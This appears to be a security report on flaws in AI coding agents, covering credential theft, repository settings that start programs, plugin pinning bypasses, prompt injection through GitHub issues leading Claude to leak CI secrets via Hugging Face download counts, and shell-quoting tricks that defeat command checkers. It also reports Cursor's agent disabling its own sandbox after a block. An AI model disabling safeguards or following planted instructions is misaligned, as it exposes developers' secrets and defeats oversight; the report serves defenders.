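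These results are better evidence than OX's headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 exposed servers. The researchers confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, but the 200,000 is an estimate. The download figure appears to be the sum of three packages that flyingpenguin lists: 73 million for Anthropic's Python toolkit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP build on Anthropic's toolkit, so one installation may count twice, and automated builds download the same package repeatedly. Neither figure measures the share of MCP connectors that an outsider could attack.

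OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, a month after Anthropic had donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", Tom's Hardware reported. Abderrahmane Smimite audited his own team's MCP server after reading OX's advisory. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, he calls OX's advisory worth reading but says its finding is narrower than a casual reader might assume from the headline.

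Anthropic has a good case for local use, because the interface is meant to start programs. But OX found the same mistake in many separate products, which suggests that the toolkits made it an easy mistake. A clear warning, or a default that accepts only programs on an allowlist, would probably have prevented some of those flaws without changing the protocol.

### A working tool that copied logins

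In May 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found that a package called `codexui-android` was stealing Codex logins without injecting any commands. Developers installed it themselves from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and it ran with their permissions.

The package let developers use Codex remotely through a web page. Eriksen's *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* describes a polished tool with a real GitHub repository and active development. It contained no malicious code for about its first month. Then its author, or someone with access to the author's npm account, began publishing the package with added code that never appeared on GitHub, so a developer who read the source there before installing would have found nothing wrong.

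The added code ran every time the program started. It looked for the Codex login file, `auth.json`, and checked it for an access or refresh token. If it found one, it encrypted the whole file and sent it to an outside server. The server's name began with "sentry", so the traffic looked like reports to Sentry, an error-tracking service that the package also used legitimately. The published files still contained a comment that the program should send the tokens "always".

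The most valuable item in the file was the refresh token. Eriksen says it doesn't expire, so a thief could impersonate the developer "indefinitely", though only until the owner or OpenAI cancels the token. Corgea, another security company, points out that uninstalling the package therefore isn't enough, and that the victim must also end the stolen sessions from a trusted device.

The same author also distributed the package through two Android apps, which downloaded it when they started and ran it in a sandbox on the phone. The user signed in to Codex inside that sandbox, so the malicious code could read `auth.json`, though the sandbox may have protected the rest of the phone.

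Nobody has published a count of the people who lost tokens. Eriksen gives 27,000 downloads a week, and The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* gives a slightly higher figure. The number of victims could be far smaller, because one person may download a package many times and the code sent nothing if it found no `auth.json`. One of the Android apps had more than 10,000 installations, but its users would have lost a Codex login only if they had signed in.

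Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026) dates Aikido's disclosure to 27 May. According to Eriksen, the package's author posted a comment about losing access to the npm account, asked Aikido to help remove the package, and then replaced the comment with a statement that didn't address the findings. Daily Security Review's *Malicious npm Package codexui-android Steals OpenAI Tokens at Scale* reports that the package is no longer on npm. Its removal stops new installations but doesn't revoke any token the package already sent.

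### Passwords inside saved approvals

Secrets can also leak without an attacker on the machine. Suppose Claude Code proposes a database command that contains the password, and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the full command, including the password, in a settings file in the project folder, `.claude/settings.local.json`. If the developer later publishes the folder on GitHub with that file in it, the password becomes public.

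In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 public copies of the settings file on GitHub, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). About 1% of them, 1,122 files, contained 1,379 secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro found another 1,160 in older versions of repositories, in a settings file that teams share and in saved conversations with agents. The total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. The secrets included database passwords, API keys and SSH credentials, which give access to remote machines, according to Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*.

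Apiiro didn't try the credentials, so some may no longer have worked. The leak seems to grow with use. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that about one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with several recent Claude models, so the cause lies in the harness. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved full commands in the project folder by default.

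The problem was already known in April 2026, when TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* described a scan of about 46,500 npm packages by the security company Lakera. The scan found the settings file in 428 packages, and 33 of these files contained live credentials. That is about one in 13, a much higher rate than Apiiro's, but Lakera scanned npm packages and Apiiro scanned GitHub repositories, and the two companies may have counted secrets differently.

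Saved approvals account for a tiny part of all leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits, and more than 24,000 that leaked through MCP servers in their first full year of wide use. But Lakera warned that ordinary secret scanners often miss credentials inside approved commands. IT Post reported on 8 November that the head of Claude Code had said on Hacker News that Anthropic was considering a way to remove secrets from saved commands. This would prevent new leaks, but owners would still have to replace any secret that is already public, because it stays in the repository's history even after the file is deleted.

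### Built-in browsers that read local files

On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in the web browsers built into five developer tools. It named the pattern EMBRACE, short for an embedded browser trusted like a real one (Zorz, 2026, *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*). An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile and doesn't let a page stored on the computer read other files there. The vendors had relaxed such limits so that agents could preview web pages and read the contents of a tab.

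In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, one malicious page in a project could read files anywhere on the computer and send them out. Codex didn't restrict local pages to the project folder. The other two did, but their check didn't cover everything a page could start. The researchers prepared a project that looked like a financial report. When a developer asked the agent to set it up, the agent offered a link to the page, and a single click on it launched the attack. On the researchers' own test machine, the page collected SSH keys, npm tokens and files of passwords and settings. A plaintext login file would presumably have been just as easy to read.

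Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, lists the vendors' responses.

| Tool | What a malicious page could do | Status on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read the developer's files | Not fixed; OpenAI said it was working on a solution |
| VS Code | Read the developer's files | Not fixed; Microsoft rejected the report |
| Claude Desktop | Read the developer's files | Anthropic rejected Forever's report but accepted a matching one from Noma Security; neither Anthropic nor Forever said whether a fix existed |
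| Cursor | Lead the agent to run a command after one key press | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | Fixed on 13 October |

Until a fix is in place, the safest course is not to open pages from unfamiliar projects in these built-in browsers.

Microsoft argued that VS Code already asks developers whether they trust a project before it enables risky features. This is reasonable up to a point, because code from a trusted project can often read the developer's files anyway. Gal Weizman of Forever Security replied that the prompt gives no real protection: "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable". His company sells monitoring for AI agents, so it gains from alarming findings, but he is probably right that most people approve such prompts to get on with their work.

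In Forever's test, Cursor's sandbox at first blocked the command. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to, so the sandbox protected the developer only while the agent left it on. The Copilot flaw matters particularly for sign-in because developers who log in through a browser rely on the address bar to tell the real GitHub from an imitation, and this browser could show GitHub's address above an attacker's page.

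### What a credential store protects

Codex keeps its login either in a plaintext file, `auth.json`, or in the operating system's credential store, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI tells people who use the file to treat it "like a password" and not to commit it to a repository or share it. Credential stores include Keychain on macOS, Credential Manager on Windows and GNOME Keyring on Linux. These stores encrypt each login, and programs request it through the operating system instead of opening a file.

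| What goes wrong | Login in a plaintext file | Login in the credential store |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes or shares the agent's settings folder | Anyone who gets the folder has the login | The login isn't in the folder |
| A page can read files but not run programs, as with EMBRACE | The page can copy the login | The page gets an encrypted copy at most |
| A package looks only for `auth.json`, like `codexui-android` | The package copies the login | The package finds nothing |
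| An injected command or package requests the login from the store | Not needed, since the file is readable | Often succeeds |
| The harness saves a command that contains a password | The password leaks | The password leaks too |

The store is better than a file, but it offers limited protection from programs that run as the developer. On Windows, and usually on Linux, any such program can request a saved login once the developer has logged in to the computer. macOS is stricter. It can limit an entry to particular programs and prompt the user about others, though a developer who is busy installing something may approve the request without much thought. `codexui-android` would have failed to get a login from the store, but only because its author hadn't written code to query it.

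An attacker may not need to see the token. An injected command can start the agent, which gets its own login from the credential store and then works with the developer's access. Servers and containers often don't have one, so agents there tend to rely on files or environment variables.

Neither form of storage helps once a thief has copied the refresh token. An OAuth extension can tie a token to a cryptographic key on the device, so that a copy is useless without the key. This would have protected the victims of `codexui-android`, as long as the key wasn't also in `auth.json`.

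## Codex CLI and Claude Code: repository files that start programs

A repository can contain settings for a coding agent, and some of those settings name programs for the agent to start. Teams use them so that everyone who clones a project gets the same tools. But anyone who can change the project's files can also choose a program that runs on each colleague's machine, sometimes before the colleague has typed anything.

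A project can list local MCP servers, which the harness launches when a session begins. It can also define hooks, commands that the harness runs at set moments, such as the start of a session or after each file edit. Git settings can specify helper programs, which run when the harness uses Git to check which files have changed. As with the Codex branch name, the model is usually not involved.

The usual safeguard is a trust prompt, which the harness displays when a developer first opens a folder to check whether they trust it. The harness should ignore the project's settings until the developer answers, but in 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly found programs that started before then.

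### Codex CLI: settings from inside the project

Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, reads its settings from a folder that can be set with an environment variable. It also used to load environment variables from the project's `.env` file. A project could therefore include its own settings folder and a `.env` file that directed Codex there. Codex then started every MCP server listed in that folder's settings without asking the user.

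Mill and Vanunu (2025) traced this flaw for the security company Check Point in *CVE-2025-61260*. Their test projects created a file and opened the calculator, and the researchers then substituted a command that gave them remote control of the machine. Codex also didn't check whether an entry had changed, so an attacker could get a harmless server through code review and replace it later. Every developer who ran Codex in the updated project would then run the new command.

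As with mcp-remote, the command ran with the developer's permissions, so it could take SSH keys, cloud tokens, source code and any Codex login kept in `auth.json`.

Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025. OpenAI fixed it on 20 August in version 0.23.0, which stops a project's `.env` file from redirecting Codex to settings inside the project. Mill and Vanunu tested the fix and found that it worked, but two public records conflict with their finding. NVD's *CVE-2025-61260 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists 0.23.0 itself as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists no available solution.

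Both entries date from April 2026 and cite Check Point's report, so they probably just misstate the version in which the flaw ended. Any later version is outside the affected range in both accounts. But a company whose scanner relies on these records may have received a critical warning that listed no fix, eight months after the fix came out.

### Claude Code: commands and an API key

Check Point also reported three flaws in Claude Code between July and October 2025. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) explains that all three used project settings.

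To demonstrate the first flaw, the researchers wrote a hook that opened the calculator when a session started. Claude Code showed its trust prompt, which said that it might execute files "with your permission". They accepted, expecting a second question before any command ran, but the calculator opened immediately. Anthropic fixed this in August by making the warning clearer.

The second vulnerability, CVE-2025-59536, bypassed that warning. Claude Code normally asked before starting a project's MCP servers, but a project's settings could approve its own servers in advance. In the researchers' test, the command opened a calculator on top of the trust prompt before they could read it. Anthropic fixed this in September, so that the servers start only after the user approves them.

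The third, CVE-2026-21852, exposed a credential without starting a program. Claude Code reads the address of Anthropic's service from an environment variable, which a project could set to a different address. Claude Code then sent its first requests to that address before the user had answered the trust prompt, and every request included the user's Anthropic API key in plain text. An API key is a long-lived string that customers use to pay for requests by volume.

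TechRadar gives severity scores of 8.7 for CVE-2025-59536 and 5.3 for CVE-2026-21852. The lower score fits a flaw that didn't give the attacker control of the developer's machine, but a thief could do more with the stolen key than run up charges. Anthropic's customers can group keys into workspaces with shared file storage, and any key in a workspace works on all its files. Donenfeld and Vanunu found a way around a rule against downloading uploaded files, then used a stolen key to read files that other team members had uploaded. A thief could also delete files or add new ones.

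The fixes came in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65, according to *TrustFall*, a report by another security company, Adversa AI. Accounts of the second fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu say that Claude Code now makes no requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. Adversa AI says that Anthropic stopped projects from setting the address at all. If the fix only delays requests, the theft could still happen once a user mistakenly accepts the prompt for a malicious folder.

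### Git settings that name a program

Git has a performance setting, `core.fsmonitor`, whose value can be a command that reports which files have changed. Git reads this setting from a file inside the repository, `.git/config`, and runs the command during routine operations such as `git status`. Claude Code used to run `git status` when it started, before showing the trust prompt, so a command set in a project's `.git/config` could run before the user had decided whether to trust the project.

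Yaniv Nizry of the security company Sonar found this flaw, then found that the first fix was too narrow. Version 2.0.34 no longer ran `git status` before the prompt, but it still ran several other Git commands. One of them could check signatures in the project's history, using a program named in another Git setting. Nizry writes in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Anthropic had closed both routes by version 2.0.71 in December 2025. He adds that Microsoft's VS Code and the JetBrains editors had the `git status` flaw in 2021.

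The old start-up behaviour returned in Claude Code 2.1.193, released in June 2026, according to GitSpawn, a study Manifold Security published on 1 September 2026. GitSpawn describes eight flaws of this kind in seven coding agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) lists the versions that Manifold and the vendors confirmed.

| Agent | Versions known to have the flaw | Status on 1 September 2026 |
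|---|---|---|
| goose | All before 1.44.0 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex CLI | 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Not listed | Fixed |
| Claude Code, at start-up | 2.1.193 | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, `ultrareview` command | 2.1.252 | Not fixed |
| Hermes Agent | 0.18.2 and 0.21.0 | Not fixed |
| Qwen Code | 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 | Not fixed |
| Grok Build | 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 | Not fixed |

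The Codex desktop apps also had the flaw, which OpenAI fixed in builds numbered 26.519. Manifold's retest on 1 September seems to be the latest public result for the four unfixed cases. Users of those agents should check the release notes for a fix and, if none is listed, assume that the flaw is still there.

In every case the helper runs with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. This happens because the harness itself starts Git in the background, while sandboxes and approvals mostly apply to commands that the model requests. OpenAI warns in its record, CVE-2026-19592, that the code can read or change the user's files and access anything else the account can. That would usually include saved GitHub and AI logins.

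An attacker can't deliver a malicious `.git/config` through an ordinary clone, because Git writes a new one on the developer's machine instead of copying the attacker's. The repository has to arrive as a folder with its `.git` directory intact, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) makes the same distinction. The need for an intact folder makes mass attacks harder, but consultants and clients often exchange projects this way, as Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* notes.

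Manifold advises anyone who receives a repository as files to read `.git/config` before starting an agent, and to be suspicious of any setting that names a program. For vendors, it recommends switching the setting off in each background call:

```
git -c core.fsmonitor=false status
```

The company grith, which sells a security layer for coding agents, tested this against a malicious `.git/config`. It reports that switching the setting off blocked the attack, but a protection that Git's developers added in 2022 did not. However, the command above covers only one setting, and Nizry's second route used a different one. A harness that runs no Git commands in an untrusted folder is safer than one that blocks known settings one at a time.

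The flaw was also easy to find, and attackers could have found it independently, as several researchers did. According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), vendors told Manifold that five of its eight reports were duplicates. OpenAI credited three unrelated research groups in its three CVE records for Codex.

### From a Git feature to outside the sandbox

Cloning a repository was enough to exploit CVE-2026-55607, a flaw in how Claude Code handled worktrees. A worktree is an extra working copy of a repository, which lets an agent work on one branch without disturbing the files of another. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-55607 Claude Code* (2026) lists the affected versions as 2.1.38 up to, but not including, 2.1.163.

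Claude Code allowed a worktree with the name `.git`, which Git reserves for its own data. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55607* explains how this led out of the sandbox on a Mac:

1. Planted instructions in the repository led the model to create a worktree with that name.
2. Git then took the repository's top folder for its own data folder, so an ordinary file in the project became Git's settings file. Clones include ordinary files.
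3. At the next routine status check, Git ran the helper that those settings named. So far the command was still inside the sandbox.
4. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, connected a folder in the project to the user's home folder. This let the attack change the start-up file of zsh, the Mac's standard shell.
5. The next time Claude Code opened a shell, zsh read the start-up file before the sandbox took effect, and the attacker's command ran with the user's full permissions.

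Anthropic's general warning that a sandboxed command can plant code in a shell's start-up file covers this kind of escape. Version 2.1.163 rejects the reserved name and no longer follows links out of the project when creating a worktree.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-55607* scores the flaw 8.8. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) records no known exploitation, but the entry dates from 29 June, when the flaw had just become public. The attack depended on the model following the planted instructions, which makes it less reliable than the others here. If it succeeded, the attacker could steal every credential that the developer's account could read.

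### Plugins that changed after review

Developers can also install plugins, which bundle hooks, MCP servers and instructions for the agent. Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a plugin has all of the user's permissions and nothing runs in a sandbox. Once the user approves the installation, the parts can start one another without further approval.

A plugin's author, or someone who takes over the author's account, could turn a good plugin into a malicious one. Marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning. A reviewer checks one version of the code, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from that version. Agents should then install only the version with that hash.

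On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR showed in *Plugin4Shell* that four agents requested a plugin's pinned version from Git but never checked what they received. Git accepts branch names that look like commit hashes, and when a branch and a commit share a name, it can use the branch. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a variant with the same result. The agent installed the replacement automatically, so the victim didn't need to click anything.

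This is another case of a harness accepting a name without checking what it refers to. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a small fix. After fetching the code, the agent computes which commit it has and stops if that commit differs from the pinned one.

Anthropic added the fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI added it in Codex 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) still named those two versions in October. Constantin reported that, as of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google had said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

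AIR, which has a product to sell, says that no marketplace can fully close the flaw and that its own marketplace's customers were not affected. The figure "millions of agents" reflects how many people use these agents, not how many have a plugin that an attacker controls. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must control the plugin's repository. Marketplaces can block the branch-name version by accepting only plugins from hosts that forbid such names, which in practice means GitHub, but this doesn't help with the Gemini CLI variant.

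### What still runs in a trusted folder

After these fixes, the updated agents mostly wait for the trust prompt. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) examined what happens after a developer accepts that prompt and before they type a request.

Since version 0.129.0, Codex has skipped each hook until the user reviews it, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up. Codex stores a hash of the hook's definition and requires another review if a project changes that definition. The hash doesn't cover scripts that the hook calls, so a project can change a script without triggering another review.

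MCP servers had no such review. When the researchers opened and trusted a test project, Codex immediately started the server that the project named. The behavior is nearly the same as in CVE-2025-61260, except that the user now accepts a trust prompt first.

For Claude Code, Datadog's researchers looked for something less obvious than a hook. Project settings can define environment variables, including `PATH`, the list of folders in which the system looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git by name during start-up. The researchers changed `PATH` so that Claude Code ran a program called `git` from the project's own folder. That program then passed the request to the real Git so that nothing seemed wrong. Blocking `PATH` would not solve the problem, because many other programs can also be controlled through environment variables, and nobody has a complete list.

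Attackers already use this approach, and Datadog Security Labs cites two cases. In a campaign that Microsoft calls Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, and VS Code then ran a task from it. In the other case, three malicious npm packages added hooks to Claude Code that ran each time the developer reopened the project.

### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

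In spring 2026, Adversa AI reported that Claude Code 2.1.129 started a project's MCP servers after a single key press. Anthropic declined the report, arguing that a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration, and that only code that runs before that consent breaks the security boundary.

Adversa AI accepts the boundary but says users can't give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't mention. Older versions of Claude Code warned that a project's MCP settings could execute code, and offered to open the folder with those servers off. Version 2.1 replaced this with "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The new text does say Claude Code will be able to execute files "here", but an MCP server can read files anywhere the user can.

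The company then compared the approval prompts of four agents. Gemini CLI's prompt lists the project's servers by name, and Cursor's mentions MCP in general terms, while Claude Code and GitHub Copilot show a generic question. All four preselect the answer that grants trust and start the servers after the user accepts. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Adversa's Alex Polyakov attributed the difference to the approval messages. In CI jobs, there may be no prompt at all, which a later section covers for Gemini CLI.

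Anthropic's argument has the same merit as Microsoft's defence of VS Code, since a trusted project's code usually runs anyway, for instance when the agent installs packages or runs tests. But a developer can sandbox those commands, and the sandbox doesn't restrict an MCP server that the harness starts by itself.

The argument also doesn't apply to code that runs before the user has agreed to trust the folder. Users affected by CVE-2025-61260, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 had not accepted anything. Neither had users affected by a separate Claude Code flaw that let a folder pass as one they already trusted, according to OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026). Anthropic agrees on this point and issued advisories. Cursor was less consistent. Within three days of Manifold's report, it fixed a flaw that ran a project's commands before the trust question, but it then closed the report as having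 no security impact and published no advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*.

Anthropic's past decisions make its position on later code harder to defend. It responded to the hooks flaw in August 2025 by improving the warning. Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*, an advisory that matches that flaw, faults the old prompt for not making clear that files could run without further confirmation. If vague wording was a vulnerability then, it's difficult to see why vaguer wording in version 2.1 was only a design choice. Anthropic also treated CVE-2026-55607 as a flaw even though the user had chosen to run Claude Code on the malicious project, so trusting a folder evidently doesn't mean accepting everything that comes out of it.

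Consent can also become outdated when a project changes. Anthropic says that Claude Code saves trust for each directory, so a developer who trusted a project in January may receive new settings in June without being asked again. Codex handles hooks better, because it ties approval to a particular definition and asks again when that definition changes. Plugin4Shell is the clearest case of this mismatch, since reviewers had approved one version and users received another.

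The more detailed prompt that researchers propose would help only people who read it, and an attacker can give a malicious server a dull name such as "linter". Datadog Security Labs doubts that developers can judge a project's safety by inspecting it, since an attacker needs only one hiding place that the reviewer misses. Adversa's stronger proposals, which don't depend on inspection, are for agents to ignore any setting by which a project approves its own servers and to refuse each new server unless the user turns it on.

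Anthropic may have moved partway towards this. Its current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, although some sessions skip it. How much the prompt helps depends on whether a project can still approve its servers in advance, as it could in the version that Adversa AI tested. Either way, administrators can turn off such approvals centrally in settings that a repository can't override.

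It is safest for an individual developer to assume that clicking "trust" runs the project's setup script. Datadog Security Labs recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Code from the project may still run there before the first prompt, but it won't have access to the developer's GitHub token.

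## Claude Code's GitHub Action: command checks that misread the shell

Nobody is present to answer a trust prompt in a CI job, so the harness has to check which of the agent's commands are safe. On 5 August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee showed at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas how an outsider could exploit those checks in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Straiker, another security company, lists his talk as *Trusted Enough to Run*. Later sections cover the Google and OpenAI cases.

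### An issue that starts the agent

Anthropic publishes a GitHub Action, a ready-made workflow component, that runs Claude Code inside a CI job. Maintainers can write the prompt and choose Claude's tools, or let people call Claude by mentioning @claude in an issue. In the second case, Anthropic's defaults determine which tools Claude may use without approval. Meged concentrated on these defaults because a flaw in them affects every project that relies on them.

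The researcher tested repositories that the vendors maintain themselves, including Anthropic's `claude-code`, with the default settings. The vendors therefore couldn't blame a customer's misconfiguration, as Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. SC Media reported similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Those projects may have been exposed, but the figure doesn't show how many were broken into.

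An attacker needed only a GitHub account with no rights in the repository. The attacker opened an issue that mentioned @claude and contained planted instructions. This started a job in which Claude read the issue. If Claude followed the instructions, it could use any tool that the defaults allowed.

The job held credentials worth stealing: its `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the project's Anthropic API key and any other secrets in the workflow. The GitHub token expires when the job ends, but the API key works until its owner revokes it.

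Two months before the talk, Microsoft (2026) had also reported that the action could expose a workflow's secrets when Claude processed untrusted GitHub content.

### Why the checker and the shell disagree

Claude has to save its work, so by default it could edit files and run `git add`, `git commit` and `git push`. Anthropic knew this was risky, and the harness put commands through 23 checks for signs of injection, such as nested commands, special characters and disguised Unicode.

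Checks like these are hard to get right because they read a command as text, and the shell changes that text before running it. The shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any commands nested inside the line. Suppose a checker blocks the harmless command `date` by searching for those four letters, and the agent submits this line:

```
da''te
```

The checker doesn't find `date`. The shell removes the empty pair of quotation marks, joins the two halves and prints today's date.

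A checker can also overlook text that matters. Since a semicolon inside single quotation marks can't start a second command, a programmer might have the checker skip anything quoted that way, to avoid false alarms. Consider this line:

```
git status '--help'
```

A checker that discards the quoted part checks only `git status`. The quoted text is harmless to the shell, but the shell removes only the quotation marks and passes `--help` to Git, which opens a manual page.

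### Three flaws and three patches

Claude Code's checker discarded single-quoted text in this way, according to Adversa AI. Meged exploited this with `git push`, which has an option that names a program. Under some conditions, Git runs that program on the machine where the push begins. With the option inside quotation marks, the command passed the check, and Git ran the attacker's code on the machine running the CI job. This is argument injection. The checks might have missed it even without the quotation marks, because the option contained none of the special characters they searched for, and recognising the danger required knowing what the option does in Git.

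Anthropic responded by removing `git push` from the shell commands that Claude could run and limiting the rest to an allowlist. Meged then examined Claude Code's own command checks, which automatically approved more than 40 commands because they only read files. A second, shorter list confined some of those commands to the project folder but omitted several that can display a file. Claude could therefore use these to read files elsewhere on the machine without asking for permission.

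A read-only command can expose a secret even though it can't damage anything. Linux makes a program's environment variables available as a file, and the job's secrets were among those variables. Meged used another quoting trick to get the file's path past a check. He got the contents out through an option that copied the results of Claude's tools into the job's summary on GitHub.

According to Meged, Anthropic at first considered the file reading outside its threat model, the set of attacks it aims to prevent. It said the lists were never meant as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to steal data. After he demonstrated one, Anthropic closed the route through the job summary. Claude could still read the files, so Meged looked for another way to send out their contents.

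He found it in WebFetch, Claude Code's built-in tool for reading web pages. WebFetch normally needs the user's permission to contact an unfamiliar site. About 98 sites were exempt so that Claude could look up documentation without interrupting the user, and one of them was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Claude Code approved the whole site, including pages controlled by an attacker. Requests to the site also bypassed the project's list of allowed tools.

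Claude couldn't upload a stolen secret to Hugging Face, so Meged used the site's public download counts to extract it. Hugging Face counts a request for a certain file in a model's repository as a download. Meged created 64 repositories, one for each character the secret might contain. Following the planted instructions, Claude requested the file from the repository that matched a character of the secret, and Meged identified the character by seeing which count rose. He repeated this until he had the whole secret.

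No single request contained the secret, so a filter that searched outgoing traffic for tokens would have found nothing. Hugging Face was also a legitimate site that worked as intended. A public counter can leak a secret, though slowly, so before putting a site on an allowlist, a company has to consider who can publish there and whether a visit leaves a trace that outsiders can see.

This last flaw, CVE-2026-54316, affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until version 2.1.163, which also fixed the worktree flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June, seven weeks before the talk, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the official record to 23 June.

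Anthropic issued the three patches over about three months. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, lists only this CVE number for the Claude Code findings, so a company that relies on a vulnerability scanner might learn about the download counter issue but not about the code execution through Git. Witts reports that all the flaws are now patched and that Anthropic has added security features to Claude Code.

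### A score of 6.0 or 9.1

OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives the download-counter flaw a severity of 6.0 out of 10 (medium) under CVSS 4.0. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists it at 9.1 (critical), but under CVSS 3.1, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

The scorers also seem to have judged the flaw differently. The 6.0 score reflects an attack that requires some condition beyond the attacker's control and some user participation, even if only normal use of Claude. It also reflects a serious loss of confidentiality, but no ability to alter data or interrupt a service. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* similarly describes the main impact as the disclosure of information.

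Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that only exposes data can't score above 8.6, so a score of 9.1 must also include damage to data or services. That is hard to justify for the counter alone, which only reveals a secret. The score makes more sense if the scorer was considering what a thief could do next, for example with a GitHub token that has write access.

For a project that lets strangers call Claude, though, a score of 6.0 is probably too low. The attacker both writes the issue and starts the job, so no other user has to act. Companies should set their priority based on how they use Claude Code. The problem is more urgent for a public repository with secrets in its jobs than for a developer who works only on private code.

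### The same mismatch in other agents

Researchers had found such errors in Claude Code before. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) credits RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security with finding a flaw in how the harness interpreted short options and a variable that the shell can turn into a space. The flaw meant a command could pass as read-only and then run arbitrary code. Claude Code also misread zsh-specific syntax for writing to files, so a command could write outside the project folder without approval. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-24053* records that version 2.0.74 fixed this second flaw. A checker has to account for which shell will run the command, because the same characters can mean different things in Bash and zsh.

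Command injection also affects other companies' coding assistants. Slides from Black Hat's Asian conference (Black Hat, 2026) list four reports of command injection each for Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro, three for Cursor, two each for Gemini CLI and Roo Code, and one for Codex, among others. These counts partly reflect where researchers looked, so they don't rank the products by safety. Two of the Claude Code reports had CVE numbers, but none of the Kiro or Cursor reports did.

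The broadest test is Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026, which examined eleven popular open-source agents that run shell commands. The company found the code in each agent that was supposed to stop dangerous commands, then tested that code with 13 to 23 disguised commands, depending on which disguises applied.

The commands fell into five groups. Some used quotation marks to split a word, as in the `date` example, or a variable that becomes a space. Others nested one command inside another, or encoded a command and had the shell decode it. The last group used ordinary, undisguised programs with options that make them delete or overwrite files.

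| Agents | Protection between the model's command and the shell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, opencode, Goose | Patterns compared with the raw text | Hermes failed in all five groups; opencode missed 16 of 16 commands and Goose 22 of 23 |
| Cline (with its optional checker), Roo Code | The line split into words, then compared with patterns | Cline missed 2 of 13 in its stricter setting and 8 of 13 in the other; Roo Code missed 4 of 18 |
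| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | A person's approval | No protection once automatic approval is on |
| OpenHands, SWE-agent | A container | Protects the computer until the user switches to local mode |
| Continue | The line split into words, with further checks on what the shell will do | None of 21 commands passed without permission |

The table shows that only five of the ten vulnerable agents had a command filter that a shell trick could defeat in the configurations tested, and Cline's was optional. The other five relied on a person or a container, which a change of settings can remove, so they too could end up running a harmful command. *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) overstates how common these filters were by describing all ten agents as having them.

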